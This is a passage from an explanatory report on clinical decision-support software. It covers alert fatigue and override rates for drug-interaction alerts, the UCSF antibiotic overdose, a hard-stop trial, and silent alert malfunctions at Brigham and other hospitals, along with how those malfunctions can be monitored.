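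It is harder to tell whether machines have eroded doctors' skill at reading ECGs. In the review that EMOttawa summarizes, residents read only 56% of tracings correctly, after machines had been printing interpretations for decades. We can't conclude from this that the machines made them worse, because doctors in training may never have been better at it.

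## Drug-interaction warnings: alert fatigue

A drug warning can fail even when it is right, because the doctor may dismiss it, whereas a wrong ECG reading does harm when the doctor accepts it. Hospital prescribing systems compare each new order with the patient's other drugs and warn the doctor if the combination could be dangerous. Doctors override most of these alerts and go ahead with the order. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by the US government, attributes this to alert fatigue and warns that clinicians come to ignore critical alerts along with trivial ones.

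### How a prescribing system checks an order

An interaction checker looks up drugs in a long list. Each entry contains a pair of drugs or drug families, a severity rating, and a message for the doctor. Suppose a patient already takes warfarin, an anticoagulant, and a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. The system looks up the antibiotic together with each drug on the patient's medication list, finds the entry for warfarin, and displays a warning before it accepts the order. For a patient who takes ten drugs, one new order means ten lookups, so patients with the most illnesses tend to trigger the most alerts.

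*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government health agency AHRQ, notes that early studies of these checks tested home-grown hospital systems that their developers could adjust to local patients. One early randomized trial found a 55% reduction in medication errors that nobody caught in time. A 2009 US law paid hospitals to adopt certified electronic health records, and later rules required them to keep interaction and allergy checks switched on. The share of hospitals with certified records rose from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014. These hospitals needed ready-made checks, and most of the tools now come from companies that did not make the record system.

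A purchased database can also add up the risks of a patient's drugs instead of looking for interacting pairs. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Geneva University Hospitals. Many drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an ECG, and a longer interval can lead to a fatal rhythm disturbance. The database scores about 1,800 substances from 0 to 3 for this risk. Amiodarone, a heart drug, scores 3 and haloperidol, an antipsychotic, scores 2, so a patient on both scores 5. At a total of 4 or more, the system interrupts the doctor and offers two choices, "continue" and "cancel". Four drugs that score 1 each would trigger the same alert.

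Buying a database spares a hospital the literature review that took up so much of the Pittsburgh group's time. But Geneva's vendor does not publish full details of its sources and methods, and it sets the threshold of 4 itself. A doctor who doubts a score therefore has less information for checking it than a MYCIN user, who could at least type WHY to see the program's reasoning.

### Why most alerts can be false

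A fairly accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. If the rule catches 9 of the 10 and also fires on 5% of the safe orders, it produces about 500 false alarms and 9 real ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe orders | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All orders | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

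Only 9 of the 509 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 1.8%, although the rule handles at least 90% of both the dangerous and the safe orders correctly. Safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

A doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right 98% of the time. At ten alerts a day, the doctor will wrongly dismiss about one a week and may never find out which, because a dangerous drug combination does not injure every patient who takes it.

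Making the rule more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught all 10 dangerous orders, only 2.0% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 5% of safe orders to 1% would help more, raising that share to 8.3%, but doctors would still see about eleven false alerts for each correct one.

### What override rates can show

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of how clinicians respond to interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%, even after adjustments that had greatly reduced the number of alerts. The results varied so much between studies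 that neither average is a reliable estimate for any one hospital.

These rates do not prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. In the invented example, a perfectly attentive doctor would act on the 9 correct alerts and override the other 500, for an override rate of 98%, which is higher than in any study O'Sullivan and colleagues report. A doctor who dismissed every alert would let nine dangerous orders through, yet the override rate in the hospital's logs would be only slightly higher, at 100%.

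A doctor can also heed a warning and still override it. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that doctors often gave "Will monitor" as a reason for an override. Simona and colleagues checked whether doctors in Geneva did monitor 154 patients after overriding a QT alert. Within a week, 92% of those on a geriatric ward and 81% of those on an orthopaedic ward had an ECG, which is the right way to monitor the risk. But the drug risk was recorded as the reason for only 3% of the ECGs, and no reason was recorded for 43%, so many may have been routine.

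Doctors changed the drugs of only three of the 154 patients. In each case, the alert had prompted the doctor to order an ECG, which showed a QT interval above 500 milliseconds, the level at which the danger rises significantly. Those three patients probably benefited from their alerts, even though the log recorded them as overridden.

Finding out how many overrides were mistakes requires reading patients' records, which Nanji and colleagues did for hospital inpatients. According to PSNet's summary of the study, clinicians at one institution overrode nearly 340,000 drug alerts of all kinds in three years. Almost all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings that a drug was unsuitable for the patient's kidney function or age were inappropriate. The institution used an old prescribing system that it had built itself, so the results may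 not apply to commercial systems.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years, clinicians there received 24,849 alerts, after unimportant warnings were screened out, and accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts.

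The same calculation gives a much worse result for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If that sample was representative, prescribers wrongly overrode about 55% of the alerts, nearly three times the share in the interaction study, although the override rate was less than a third higher. These estimates are rough because both studies' samples came from a small number of prescribers.

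O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the rate of inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Hospitals' alerts differ in quality, but reviewers probably also disagree about what a careful doctor should have done.

### Is it fatigue?

Alert fatigue is the causal claim that doctors dismiss good alerts because they have seen too many useless ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue was present. Only one article had one, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

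Ray and colleagues suggest that if fatigue caused the overrides, doctors would override every type of alert at a similar rate. In an earlier outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, the rates differed considerably between types. Interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alert's design may not have made it clear. A hospital with that problem would gain little by cutting alerts and might do better to explain the danger more plainly. A high override rate can also mean that the alert is faulty.

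Evidence on whether exposure to more alerts leads to more overrides is mixed. In the kidney study, prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, and the rest overrode an average of 70%. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but doctors who see many patients with kidney disease would also trigger more of these alerts and need them less. Another study, summarized by PSNet, found that primary care clinicians overrode more alerts when one patient triggered several. Their overrides did not increase with overall workload or with repeated exposure to the same alert, which does not fit easily with a simple account of fatigue.

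Another possibility is habit. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari suggests that overriding becomes an automatic response that lets clinicians get through their work quickly. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. This would be a much better measure than the override rate, but it could miss a habit that doctors formed before the baseline.

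### Effects on patients

Drug-interaction alerts have not clearly protected patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight studies since 1990 that compared care with and without the alerts well enough to include. The eight studies, seven of them randomized trials, covered 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly. The odds of the intended response roughly doubled, though the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. The harmful interactions that the alerts targeted did not fall significantly.

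The best estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of such an interaction, with a range from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. The alerts could therefore have a worthwhile benefit that the studies were too small to detect. Deaths were rare, at 0.14% of patients with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

AHRQ's review is more favourable. It found moderately strong evidence that decision support for prescribing reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. But the review covered many kinds of support besides interaction alerts. PSNet's primer attributes much of the benefit of computerized ordering to standard doses and legible orders. Both reviews could be right if prescribing systems prevent errors mainly through features other than interaction alerts.

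### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) received about 39 times the correct dose of an antibiotic after a doctor and a pharmacist had each dismissed a warning. Robert Wachter, a physician there, reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor*. These warnings concerned a dose, not an interaction, but the doctor and pharmacist were handling a large volume of drug alerts of all kinds.

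*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) describes a 16-year-old boy who had come in for a colonoscopy and needed one 160-milligram tablet of Septra. A pharmacist had asked the resident physician to correct an earlier order so that the dose came to 160 milligrams. The system defaulted to the earlier order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The resident typed 160, intending the total dose, and the order became 160 milligrams for every kilogram the boy weighed, or 38½ tablets.

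The system warned first the resident and then the pharmacist of an overdose, and both closed the alert. Robert Wachter writes in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. The pharmacists' monthly total is about fifty times the number of patients for whom HELP produced drug suggestions over four years in the 1970s.

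*Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) reports that the alerts did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. According to PSNet's primer, colleagues had advised the resident to "just ignore the alerts".

A robot then packed the tablets, so no pharmacist had to count out 38 of them. The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and found the dose strange. Wachter explains in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015) that the nurse assumed the order had already passed through a robust safety system. *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (The World, 2016) recounts that the nurse thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode instead. The scanner confirmed a dose of 39 tablets because it could check them only against the order,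 which was wrong. Hours after swallowing the tablets, the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The advice from the resident's colleagues is good evidence that dismissing alerts had become normal at UCSF. But alert fatigue explains only the two dismissed warnings. The nurse made the opposite mistake and trusted the same system's confirmation too much, which is closer to automation bias.

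One case cannot show how many overdoses the alerts prevented. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter said that care is far safer with computers than without them.

### A warning that doctors could hardly override

If doctors dismiss a warning too easily, a hospital can use a hard stop, an alert that blocks the order. Strom and colleagues tested a nearly absolute hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006–07 and published the results in 2010. The alert targeted warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one of the few drug pairs that Strom considered proven dangerous.

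Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, report that the alert told doctors the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A doctor who believed this had to telephone the pharmacy. Doctors could bypass the block on screen only by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, and they did this for only seven alerts. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this system or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the doctor about the risk.

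The block changed prescribing far more than ordinary alerts do. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not re-enter the order within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have set off the alert. This measure may overstate the block's effect, because a doctor who got the drug by phoning the pharmacy might also not have re-entered the order.

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily. That resembles fatigue as Ray and colleagues would measure it. However, 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts, an average of three to four each, so few can have tired of this particular warning through repetition. They may have learned how to get around it, or carried over habits from other alerts.

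The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny half the clinicians an alert that it was sure would work. After six months the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no sign that the delays had injured anyone.

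Alerts involved only 52 patients in that group. If the four were among them, the block interfered with necessary treatment for about one in thirteen. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who went on to take both drugs.

The hospitals returned to phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, sometimes with good reason. A hard stop on a less dangerous pair would prevent less harm and could delay just as much treatment, so few interactions are likely to justify a hard stop.

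### Reducing the number of alerts

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to show doctors fewer alerts. PSNet's primer mentions a US Veterans Affairs program that combined better-designed alerts with training for primary care doctors and achieved a small but useful reduction in alerts. Even a much larger cut might not be enough. If the hospital in the invented example removed 200 of its 500 false alarms and kept every correct alert, only 2.9% of the remaining 309 alerts would be correct, and doctors would have almost as much reason as before to dismiss them.

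Choosing which alerts to remove is also hard. Wachter recommends removing any that people always click past, and imagines computers that learn from past overrides when to suppress a warning. Relying on overrides would work for allergy alerts like those in Nanji's inpatient study, where nearly all the overrides were appropriate. It would be dangerous for the kidney alerts, because prescribers dismissed most of them, usually wrongly. A program trained on those overrides would learn to withhold warnings that patients needed. Somebody has to judge whether the overrides were right before using them as a guide. Software vendors also have a legal motive to leave the warnings in place.

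Ranking alerts by severity lets a hospital interrupt doctors only for the most serious ones and show the rest in the margin of the screen. UCSF's system lacked such a ranking. But ranking alone is not enough. Geneva's system interrupted doctors only for its highest risk category, and treatment still changed only three times among 154 patients. Most of those alerts came from combinations of low- and moderate-risk drugs whose scores added up to 4.

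Using more of the patient's own data looks more promising. Routine drugs alone would have triggered 82 of the 154 Geneva alerts. The other 72 depended on drugs prescribed for use as needed, and few patients had taken enough of these in the previous day to matter. A system that counted only the doses nurses had given would drop many of these alerts, although it might miss a patient who took one of the drugs later.

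Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing?* (2021) gives a more extreme example from a study by Shah and colleagues. Over a year, clinicians at one hospital overrode every alert about adjusting doses for poor kidney function. The hospital's purchased alert system did not calculate the patient's kidney function, check whether the patient was on dialysis or suggest another drug. In an older system built in-house, kidney alerts had been the most useful kind.

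Better alerts need more upkeep because a rule that uses kidney function, like HELP's potassium rule, depends on a working connection to the laboratory. Patient Safety Solutions recommends having a committee approve each alert, then checking after one, three and six months how often it fires and what it achieves. It also suggests replacing some alerts with standard order sets, but warns that these can contain outdated advice.

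The response to an alert also depends on who receives it and when. A 2019 review, summarized by PSNet, found that sending different alerts to prescribers and pharmacists was the most successful way to reduce fatigue. This agrees with the experience of HELP and the Philadelphia hospitals, provided the pharmacists have time to read their alerts. In Awdishu and colleagues' study of patients with kidney disease, prescribers responded to 55.6% of alerts that appeared as they ordered a drug, but only 10.3% of alerts about drugs the patient was already taking.

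### Dangerous orders that set off no alert

The systems that produce so many false alarms also miss many dangerous orders. Classen and colleagues tested how well prescribing systems at more than 2,300 hospitals identified medication errors, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. That year the systems scored 98.4% on drug allergies, but only 33.2% on drugs that are unsafe given the patient's diagnosis.

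Missing patient information probably explains many of the misses and many of the false alarms. A system can flag a drug the patient is allergic to using only the drug's name and a list of allergies, but to flag a drug that is dangerous in heart failure it also needs the patient's diagnosis, which may appear only in a doctor's notes.

A hospital could raise its score by switching on more alerts, but doctors might then read fewer of them. The tests measure whether the system responds to a dangerous order, not whether a busy doctor would heed the alert. UCSF's system would have received full credit on such a test for the order of 38½ tablets, because it warned both the resident and the pharmacist.

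## Brigham and Women's Hospital: alerts that failed unnoticed

Many of the dangerous orders that prescribing systems miss were never covered by a working rule. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, however, alerts that had worked for years stopped appearing, and one of these faults lasted more than three years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated two of the hospital's silent failures, which are faults with no visible error, and two faults that produced large numbers of unwanted alerts. The hospital had written its own outpatient record system, so the investigators could read the source code and interview the people who built it. Hospitals with commercial software can seldom do either.

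### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone, the heart drug in the Geneva example, often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive. The Brigham wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly test of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Its rule, in plain English, was:

> IF the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year AND has had no TSH test in the past year, THEN suggest ordering one.

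The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the record system's code for the drug changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It failed only for patients who started the drug after the change. The rule applied only after a patient had taken amiodarone for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first twelve months. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

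Adam Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the record system for a study comparing different vendors' software. He picked this alert as an example, but it did not appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year without a TSH test. The hospital's staff traced the problem to the code and corrected the rule the next day, 39 months after the fault began.

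To estimate how many alerts had gone missing, the investigators took the daily counts from before and after the fault and fitted a linear model to them:

expected alerts in a day = *a* + *b* × date + *c* × weekend

Here "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. The number *b* allows for the usual growth in alerts over time, and *c* for the much smaller number at weekends. The model's predictions for the period of the fault added up to 33,293 alerts, but the system had produced only 23,519:

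33,293 − 23,519 = 9,774 missing alerts, or 29% of those expected.

That percentage includes the first year, when nothing was missing. If the expected alerts were spread evenly, about 40% of those due in the remaining 27 months failed to appear. The estimate also depends on the earlier trend having continued. If doctors had started prescribing less amiodarone in those years, the model would have counted some of the resulting fall as missing alerts.

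Fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because the same alert can appear many times for one patient. Wright and colleagues do not report how many patients missed a test or whether any were harmed.

### Stray conditions, an upgrade and a restarted server

After finding the amiodarone fault, the team graphed the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. They immediately noticed one in the alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The alert had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had carried on as usual.

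The investigators had difficulty finding out what had happened. Staff were supposed to record every rule change in a separate database, which showed no change to this rule since 2006. The investigators then read the source code and discovered that the system also logged edits automatically. That log showed several changes at about the right times, but a software error had made it impossible to work out their order or exact dates. The team had to restore backup tapes from before and after the fault and compare the two versions of the rule.

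Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one about the patient's sex and the other about smoking. Neither specified which patients to match, and the program treated empty conditions as false, so the rule could not apply to any child. The investigators suspect an analyst had meant to edit a different rule. If so, the analyst would have tested that other rule and found nothing wrong. Somebody later removed the stray conditions, again without recording it. Over 850 days, the program failed to issue an estimated 176,708 lead alerts, or about 208 a day.

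The third fault came from a software upgrade that included a small change to the reminder code, meant to stop variables with common names from interfering with one another. The change was supposed to make the code easier to maintain without affecting what it did. Instead, reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times over. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. The system produced 1,240,017 alerts while the fault lasted, compared with an expected 380,835. Users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the problem within a few days.

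The fourth fault began outside the record system. An alert suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. To keep the rule simple, its developers had it look up the group of drugs in a separate drug-classification service instead of listing each one. When the server running that service restarted, a database problem caused the service to report that the group contained no drugs. The alert then appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin. In 19 days it fired 94,343 times, about 69,600 more than expected. Users began reporting the problem almost immediately, but the teams involved took several weeks to find the cause and repair it.

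The classification service reduced upkeep, since nobody had to edit the rule when a new drug joined the group, but it also introduced a new way for the alert to fail.

### Why nobody reports a missing alert

The two faults that produced too many alerts ended within days or weeks, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted more than two years. Four cases are few, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby boy knows it is wrong, but one who sees no lead-test reminder for a two-year-old may suppose that the child was tested recently or is a month too young for the rule. To recognize the missing reminder as a fault, the doctor would have to know without it that the child needed a test.

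Alert fatigue may add to the problem. Clinicians who receive too many alerts have little reason to complain about receiving fewer.

User reports also did not always reach the right people. Wright and colleagues found that staff using the system often knew about malfunctions, but software developers and patient safety leaders were mostly unaware of them.

### The same faults at other hospitals

The Brigham had built its own record system, so the faults might have been unique to it. To find out, the investigators surveyed a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the senior doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction in their decision support, and 11 had seen four or more a year. Eighteen had traced malfunctions to software upgrades, and 18 to changes in codes or data fields. None was totally confident that their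 hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

The survey cannot show how common malfunctions are. It went to the members of a professional association, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction were probably more likely to answer. Undetected faults bias the result in the other direction, because nobody can report them. The survey is better evidence that the Brigham was not unusual, since nearly all the association's members seem to have worked with commercial systems.

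Two years later, many of the same researchers published a larger collection. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, sorted 68 cases from 14 American sites by cause. The six most common causes account for 58 of them:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 | An analyst entered a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 |
| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 | A rule for patients on heparin left out one type of heparin |
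| New code or drug, rule not updated | 10 | A monitoring alert ignored a new brand of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Moving a rule between computer systems | 7 | An untested rule went live along with a finished batch |
| Change in the values a rule receives | 6 | The system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |

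More than half of the rules (37 of 68) had been wrong since the day they went live. The other 31 worked at first and failed later, usually because something they depended on had changed. The people who made these changes often didn't know that a rule would be affected. Pharmacies control the list of drug codes and laboratories control the list of test codes, while a different team maintains the alerts.

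A change in how a laboratory reports results can break an alert even if the alert's code stays the same. Albert (2020), in an article for pathologists, recounts a case involving troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. An alert checked whether emergency patients with a heart attack had received aspirin, and one of its triggers was a troponin level above 0.5. The laboratory began reporting undetectable levels as "less than 0.01", which was more accurate than the old wording and clear to any doctor. But the software treated the "less than" sign as a very large number, so the alert appeared for patients with no detectable troponin. Emergency doctors soon complained. If the software had skipped the result instead, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

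New products can also suppress an alert. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe a reminder to offer treatment to smokers who were not taking a drug to help them quit. The rule's list of such drugs included varenicline, which for years was available only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The hospital's drug database automatically added the spray to the list, and smokers who used it stopped triggering the reminder. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked the list. At several organizations, eye drops containing timolol, a beta-blocker, had also suppressed alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients.

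In the collection of 68 cases, 33 rules fired when they should not have and 18 failed to fire when they should. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, since users reported 37 of the 68 faults and they mostly notice unwanted alerts. One hospital used an outside service to advise doctors on whether a scan was appropriate. For four days, a connection fault kept the service's advice from reaching the record system. The service's alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, but the hospital received no complaints. It found the fault only because a program was monitoring the number of alerts.

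### A systematic search in Oregon

Most of these faults were found by chance. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes a deliberate search for them at Oregon Health and Science University, which used software from Epic, a large American vendor. One researcher inspected five years of history for 226 locally written alerts and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. Four were malfunctions and eight had ordinary explanations. Neither users nor analysts had known about any of the four malfunctions.

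One of the four was a reminder to give patients a flu vaccination before they went home. An analyst switched it off each spring and on again each autumn, from memory. In two of the five winters it stayed off because the analyst was on leave. Another alert checked that cancer patients had a recorded height, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped working when the hospital abolished the "department" the rule applied to. In the software, a department is mainly a unit for billing and scheduling, so it can disappear while the clinic keeps treating the same patients.

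The third case involved enoxaparin, an anticoagulant. The hospital had set up a dummy entry for the drug, which led doctors to a standard set of orders. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy added the real drug to the list that doctors searched, and they chose it instead. The alert recognized only the dummy entry, so it appeared fewer than ten times a month, when it had previously appeared 60 to 100 times.

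The investigators never fully explained the fourth failure. Someone had edited a heart disease rule so that more drugs would suppress its alert, but the number of alerts at least doubled.

They could not classify the remaining nine suspicious changes, because some were three to five years old and the software had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (one alert active for one month is one alert-month) is a little over one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained changes were also malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year. Both rates leave out rules that were wrong from the start and never changed their behaviour.

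### Watching the number of alerts

Charting alert counts is the most direct way to catch silent failures, because the charts show a fall that no individual doctor can see. An expert needs a lot of time to review every chart, so Kassakian and colleagues also tried control charts, a method from factory quality control. A control chart sets limits around an alert's average count, and a count outside them suggests a change that isn't due to chance. For an alert that normally appears 100 times a month, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about √100 = 10, so limits three standard deviations from the average would be 70 and 130. Further tests look for signs of smaller but lasting changes, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average.

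The method could handle 154 of the 226 rules, because the others had no stable baseline period. It flagged 18 of the 19 changes in those rules that the expert had found suspicious, a sensitivity of 95%. But it also flagged 44 rules that the expert had considered normal, so its positive predictive value was only 29%. These figures compare the charts with one person's judgement, and most of the changes that the expert picked out were not confirmed faults. At most four of the 62 flagged rules, about 6%, had a confirmed malfunction, though nobody investigated the 44 that the expert had considered normal. The people who maintain alerts could end up with too many false alarms, as the doctors who receive them do.

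More elaborate methods face the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. In *Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Liu, Wright and colleagues designed one to run daily and allow for weekly patterns in hospital work. They tested it on 14 rules with 22 known changes, all from a large teaching hospital. When they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of normal days, it took an average of 3.3 days to detect a change. At 5%, the average fell to 1.2 days. These rates apply to each rule, so a hospital with the Brigham's 201 alerts would get about two false alarms a day at the stricter setting and ten at the looser one.

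The researchers also altered real alert counts to see how small a change the method could detect. It did well when they halved the number of alerts, but when they cut the number by a sixth, neither it nor any of the methods it was compared with did much better than random guessing. The amiodarone fault would have been even harder to detect, because the count never fell by close to a sixth from one day to the next.

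Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six statistical models on alerts with known faults at the Brigham. Five of the models detected the fault in the lead alert and a fault in a vaccination alert. Only the sixth detected the amiodarone fault. A hospital that relied on one model could therefore miss a whole type of failure, and it would have to choose the model before knowing which type would occur.

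Alert counts can also miss a rule that has been wrong since its first day, because there is no normal period for comparison. Comments from doctors who override an alert can expose some of these rules. One alert wrongly recommended blood tests for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, and its maintainers learned of the mistake from comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Doctors can leave these comments only when an alert appears, so they don't expose rules that fail to fire. Counts may also look normal while an outside service becomes too slow to be useful. Rubins, Wright and colleagues point out in *Importance of clinical decision support system response time monitoring* that hospitals generally do not monitor response times.

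### Testing rules and recording changes

Monitoring finds a fault after it has begun to affect patients. To catch faults earlier, Wright and colleagues recommend regression tests, like those the Pittsburgh group ran on its stored cases, after every rule change and every major software upgrade. They want someone other than the rule's author to run these tests in the live system. A single test patient, a two-year-old with no lead result, would have exposed the lead fault on its first day.

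Such a test could have missed the amiodarone fault. A test patient created before November 2009 would still have had code 40, so the alert would have kept appearing for that patient indefinitely. To detect the fault, someone would have had to create a new patient and order the drug the way a doctor now would. Test sets therefore also need to be updated as the system changes.

Testing everything after every change is also unrealistic, according to Kassakian and colleagues, because other parts of a record system change so often. Some hospitals forbid tests in the live system, so they can't easily tell whether a rule works there. An easier safeguard is software that lists every rule that depends on a given code, so that a pharmacist can see which rules could break before changing the code. Oregon had a system that warned analysts about such changes, but people had to maintain its list of connections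 by hand. Wright and colleagues suggest an automatic notice whenever an existing drug becomes available in a new form, which would have flagged the nasal spray.

Reliable records of changes would make faults much quicker to explain, though they would not prevent them. The Brigham's written log was incomplete and its automatic log was broken. Oregon's software could have kept old versions of each rule, but the hospital had not used that option. Albert also reports advice that laboratories keep a log of malfunctions so that staff can recognize a problem they have seen before.

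The Mayo Clinic has tried a broader review that depends less on statistics. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers showed graphs of the worst alerts to an existing panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, who could discuss them all in one meeting. When the panel did not recognize an alert, the researchers interviewed the people who had built it and those who received it.

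That alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection, and it began firing much more often in April 2023. It did so because the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and nobody had changed the alert's logic. The alert was first meant for infection-control staff but later began interrupting nurses, many of them new, who felt that this work was not their job. The researchers recommended sending it silently to infection-control staff alone. No test of the software would have found this problem, because the logic contained no error.

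Mayo's method is poorly suited to finding silent failures. It starts with the alerts that staff override most, and an alert that has stopped appearing has no overrides. A hospital would also need to review the alerts with the fewest overrides and check whether each should be appearing more often.

Al Wahsh and colleagues found it unclear who on the clinical side was in charge of improving an alert after its release, and recommended that each alert have a continuing owner. In the 2018 collection, Wright and colleagues argue that hospitals are ultimately responsible for the decision support they use, even if they bought it from a vendor, but that vendors should give them the tools to monitor it.

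## QRISK2 and Practice Fusion: who answers for faulty or corrupted advice

In *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985), Randolph Miller of the INTERNIST-1 project, the philosopher Schaffner and the lawyer Meisel asked what legal status a computer program has when it gives medical advice, who should use such programs, and how anyone could tell whether one was safe. They thought there were few if any definitive answers yet.

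When advice is wrong, responsibility could fall on the doctor who followed it, the practice or hospital that installed the software, the company that sold it, or the people who supplied its medical content. Official documents from two later cases record who did the repair work and who paid. In England, a calculator gave family doctors wrong estimates of heart risk for up to seven years. In the United States, a maker of health records software let an opioid manufacturer shape an alert about pain.

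### Wrong heart-risk scores in England

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors and academics developed it from general practice and socio-economic data, so its numbers came from patient data, as the Leeds program's did. A company called ClinRisk produced the calculator, and another, TPP, built it into SystmOne, its record system for general practices.

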